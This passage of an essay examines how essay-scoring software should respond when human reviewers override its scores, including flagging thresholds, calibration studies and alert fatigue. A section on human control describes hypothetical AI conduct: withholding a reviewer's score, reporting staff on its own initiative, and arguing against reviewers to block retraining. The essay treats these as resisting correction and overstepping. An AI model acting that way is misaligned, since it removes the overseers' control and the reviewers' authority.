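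Flagging puts no pressure on the reviewer while she decides. An auditor who sees hundreds of overrides together can also find patterns that no single prompt would reveal, such as bias against certain schools. But flags take time to read, and staff are monitored more closely. A reviewer who knows that her manager sees every override, but none of the cases where she agreed with the system, has a good reason to accept the system's judgment. Sending the auditor a random sample of those cases too, without reviewers' names, would reduce that incentive.

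A flag also lets the human's decision stand only until a second reader reviews it. If the second reader lowers the score back to 2 after the university has made an offer, the applicant is worse off than if the first reader had never raised it. Second readings therefore need to happen before results go out.

### Can software disagree and still accept human control?

Deferring may seem like the only response that respects human control of AI, a principle some developers now write rules about. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. The draft's single overriding objective is that "humans must retain meaningful control over AI" (Tilo, 2026, *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*). The company opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

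According to Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026), the draft code bars models from resisting correction or shutdown by authorised people, evading oversight or concealing their actions. It also requires models to make their reasoning visible and stay within the bounds operators set.

A system can object to an override and still defer to it, just as a junior examiner can object to a mark at a meeting and then enter the mark the chair decided on. If a reviewer changes the software's 2 for organisation to a 5, the software can show her the rubric's line on organisation, let her keep the 5 and record it in the file. It would be resisting if it left the 2 in the file or held the 5 back until the deadline had passed. A rule that a supervisor must approve the change also holds it back, but if the university made that rule, control has moved from the reviewer to the supervisor, not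 to the software.

Whether a flag is appropriate depends partly on who decided to send it. A university can instruct its software to report every three-point disagreement to an auditor, and tell reviewers about these reports. A model that reported a reviewer to the dean on its own initiative would exceed its task, which the draft code prohibits. Flags that staff don't know about are also hard to reconcile with a ban on concealed actions, even if managers approved them.

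AI safety researchers use the term corrigibility for a deeper version of this issue. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* defines it as an AI's willingness to let its creator modify its preferences, and explains that researchers expected AIs to resist such changes because a rational agent should want to preserve its preferences.

Overriding one essay score is a much smaller matter than changing the program, since it leaves the rubric and training as they were. Overrides do affect the program if the university retrains it on them. Arguing that an essay deserves a 2 is still part of scoring it, but a program that argued with reviewers in order to prevent the retraining would be resisting correction.

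### A rule for flagging

Whether to flag an override depends on five quantities:

- p is the chance that the override is wrong;
- r is the chance that a second reader repairs a wrong override;
- w is the chance that the second reader spoils a right one;
- L is the loss from one wrong score;
- c is the cost of the second reading.

Flagging prevents an expected loss of p·r·L. It costs c, plus the expected harm from spoiling overrides that were right, which is (1 − p)·w·L. So the system should flag when:

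p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·w·L

Dividing by L and solving for p gives:

p > (w + c/L) ÷ (r + w)

Suppose the second reader corrects 70% of wrong overrides and mistakenly reverses 10% of right ones. Even ignoring the time her review takes, flagging does more good than harm only if p, the probability that the override is wrong, exceeds 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5%. Higher stakes don't change this threshold, because they make the second reader's mistakes more serious too.

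The reader's time raises the threshold. In the table, a reading is assumed to take two minutes, as at Virginia Tech, and L is the reading time the university would spend to avoid one wrong score.

| Reading time worth spending to avoid one wrong score | Flag if p is above |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 63% |
| 10 minutes | 38% |
| 30 minutes | 21% |
| 2 hours | 15% |

The admissions reader in the hypothetical audit caught 55% of wrong scores and changed 6% of right ones. If the program is wrong on a tenth of 1,000 essays, she makes 109 overrides, 55 corrective and 54 wrong, so about half are corrective (p ≈ 50%). Flagging all of them would fix about 38 of the wrong overrides and undo about 6 of the corrective ones, which would cut the errors left after review from 99 to 67. The extra reading would take a little over three and a half hours, or about seven minutes for each error removed.

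Sending her acceptances to the same second reader would be a mistake. Only 45 of the 891 (5%) are wrong, so the second reader would correct about 32 scores and make about 85 correct ones wrong. The second reader might introduce fewer errors by changing only scores that were far off. An auditor should still read a sample of acceptances to estimate how many errors get through, but without changing the scores.

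A more accurate program makes the same reviewer's overrides less reliable. If the program is wrong on 20% of essays, about 30% of her overrides are wrong, but if it is wrong on only 5%, about 67% of them are. A university that upgrades its software should therefore recalculate p, even if its reviewers work as before.

The second reader's accuracy matters as much as the first's. If the second reader corrects 90% of wrong overrides (r) and wrongly reverses 5% of right ones (w), a second reading helps on average when the probability that the override is wrong (p) is above about 5%. If the second reader reverses right and wrong overrides equally often, p must be above 50%. The university can measure r and w with seeded cases, and it should hide the earlier scores from the second reader to avoid anchoring.

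The rule also treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. A child protection office might consider wrongly closing a case three times as bad as needlessly investigating one. With the same second reader, and ignoring reading time, its system should flag a worker's decision to close a case whenever p is above about 4.5%. This could justify a check like Allegheny's, which covers only decisions not to investigate.

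Overrides differ widely in p, which an average doesn't show. A score-gap threshold like Virginia Tech's is a crude way to pick out the doubtful ones. Reason codes are another, if past audits show which reasons tend to be sound. The software's confidence in its own score may be more useful than either.

### When the software is confident

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested when an AI should decide alone and when it should assist a person. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true.

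People did better than the AI when it was unsure. When its estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. But when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

Each statement had only two possible answers, so where people did worse than the AI, they must have been wrong more than half the time they disagreed with it. In the flagging rule, p was above 50% when the AI was confident and below 50% when it wasn't.

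The second stage compared five ways of dividing the work, using new participants. The table adds the AI's accuracy when it decides everything.

| Who decides | What people see about each statement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Nothing from the AI | 68.9% |
| People | The AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People | One of three broad levels | 72.5% |
| AI | – | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Nothing from the AI | 74.7% |
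| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked best, and showing people the estimate for the statements assigned to them added almost nothing. But when people had to decide every case, as an institution may require for exam marks or benefits, the estimate clearly helped.

People also tried less hard when the AI was sure, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. This only modestly reduced the quality of their own information. Overconfidence mattered more. Of the statements people called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's excessive trust in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI. Participants saw the right answer after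 every statement, so a few dozen rounds of feedback evidently didn't fix their overconfidence.

An August 2026 revision of the paper adds a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which was right 86.4% of the time on its own. If people decided every statement with its help, the predicted accuracy would be 83.0%. The best division of work would give people 13.9% of the statements and reach 86.7%, barely better than the AI alone. These predictions combine the new model's estimates with the human results from 2024, so they assume that people would respond to it as they did to GPT-4o.

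Essay readers have different training from these participants, and essays have no answer key. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied professionals, asking 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain.

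The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. An essay reader can make the same mistake when she and the program share a bias, such as scoring essays with unusual layouts too low.

Both experiments support contesting or flagging an override when a well-calibrated program is confident, and deferring when it is unsure. To calibrate a program that grades essays, the university needs experts to re-mark a sample so that it can check how often scores given with 90% confidence are right. Neither experiment had the AI respond to a person who disagreed with it, so they help to decide when a program should contest an override but don't show that contesting works.

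### Asking for a judgement first

A university can also act before any disagreement arises by asking reviewers to record a provisional score and a one-line reason before they see the system's score. Judging first made the trainee teachers in Yan's study and the mock jurors in Spain more resistant to bad advice.

But it may make readers who, like the fact-checkers, already trust their own judgement too much even harder to correct. The fact-checking study suggests that professionals may know their own abilities well but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves. This is only a hypothesis, but a university could test it by comparing how often its readers keep wrong first scores with how often they abandon right ones.

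In one version of the radiology experiment, participants diagnosed each patient without the AI, then with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected the quality of diagnoses. However, they used this design to make sure that memories of earlier readings weren't distorting the results, so the finding is weak evidence about prompting people to think first.

Human-first review requires a full reading of every essay. An office that can't do this could have readers score a random fifth of essays before seeing the software's score, as long as the software picks those essays before showing its own score. The office could also use them to see how much the software's scores were influencing readers on the rest.

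### Reasons for accepting a score

If a system asks for a reason only when reviewers disagree, as Poland's did, they can avoid writing one by agreeing. Asking for a reason for every decision removes that incentive but takes more time. If each reason takes a minute, the reader in the audit would spend under two hours explaining her 109 overrides and nearly 17 hours explaining all 1,000 decisions. She would probably start typing "agree" or copying the program's own rationale. A reason for accepting should therefore cite something in the essay, such as the sentence that best supports the score.

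A faster method is to ask the reader for written reasons on a random tenth of decisions, and to tell her which ones only after she has entered her score. This takes about as long as explaining every override, but she can't avoid the writing by accepting the system's score. The university would lose the written explanations for most overrides, though it could recover some of that information by having her choose a reason from a short list whether she accepts or overrides.

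### When reviewers stop reading the warnings

Alert fatigue sets in when people see so many needless warnings that they dismiss them unread. Prescribing software in hospitals causes it by flagging so many possible drug interactions that doctors click past most of the warnings.

A scoring system that contested every disagreement could easily have the same effect. In Ghana, reviewers' first grades differed from GPT-4's on 64% of answers, or nearly four disagreements per six-question application. Many of the prompts would also be mistaken. If the program is wrong on a fifth of essays, about 70% of the audited reader's overrides are right, and the system would contest those too. Once she stops reading the prompts, they add a click without correcting her wrong overrides.

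Requiring stronger grounds for a prompt is therefore better than making the prompt more insistent. The software could contest an override only when it is confident, the change affects an outcome such as a pass, and it can cite specific evidence. It could send other doubtful overrides to an auditor in a weekly batch, though auditors tire of needless flags too.

The office can watch for fatigue by recording how long reviewers spend on each prompt and how often they withdraw an override. A falling withdrawal rate might reflect better overrides rather than fatigue. The office can find out which by planting test cases in which it contests some overrides it knows to be right and some it knows to be wrong. Reviewers who withdraw the right and wrong ones equally often are no longer weighing the objection.
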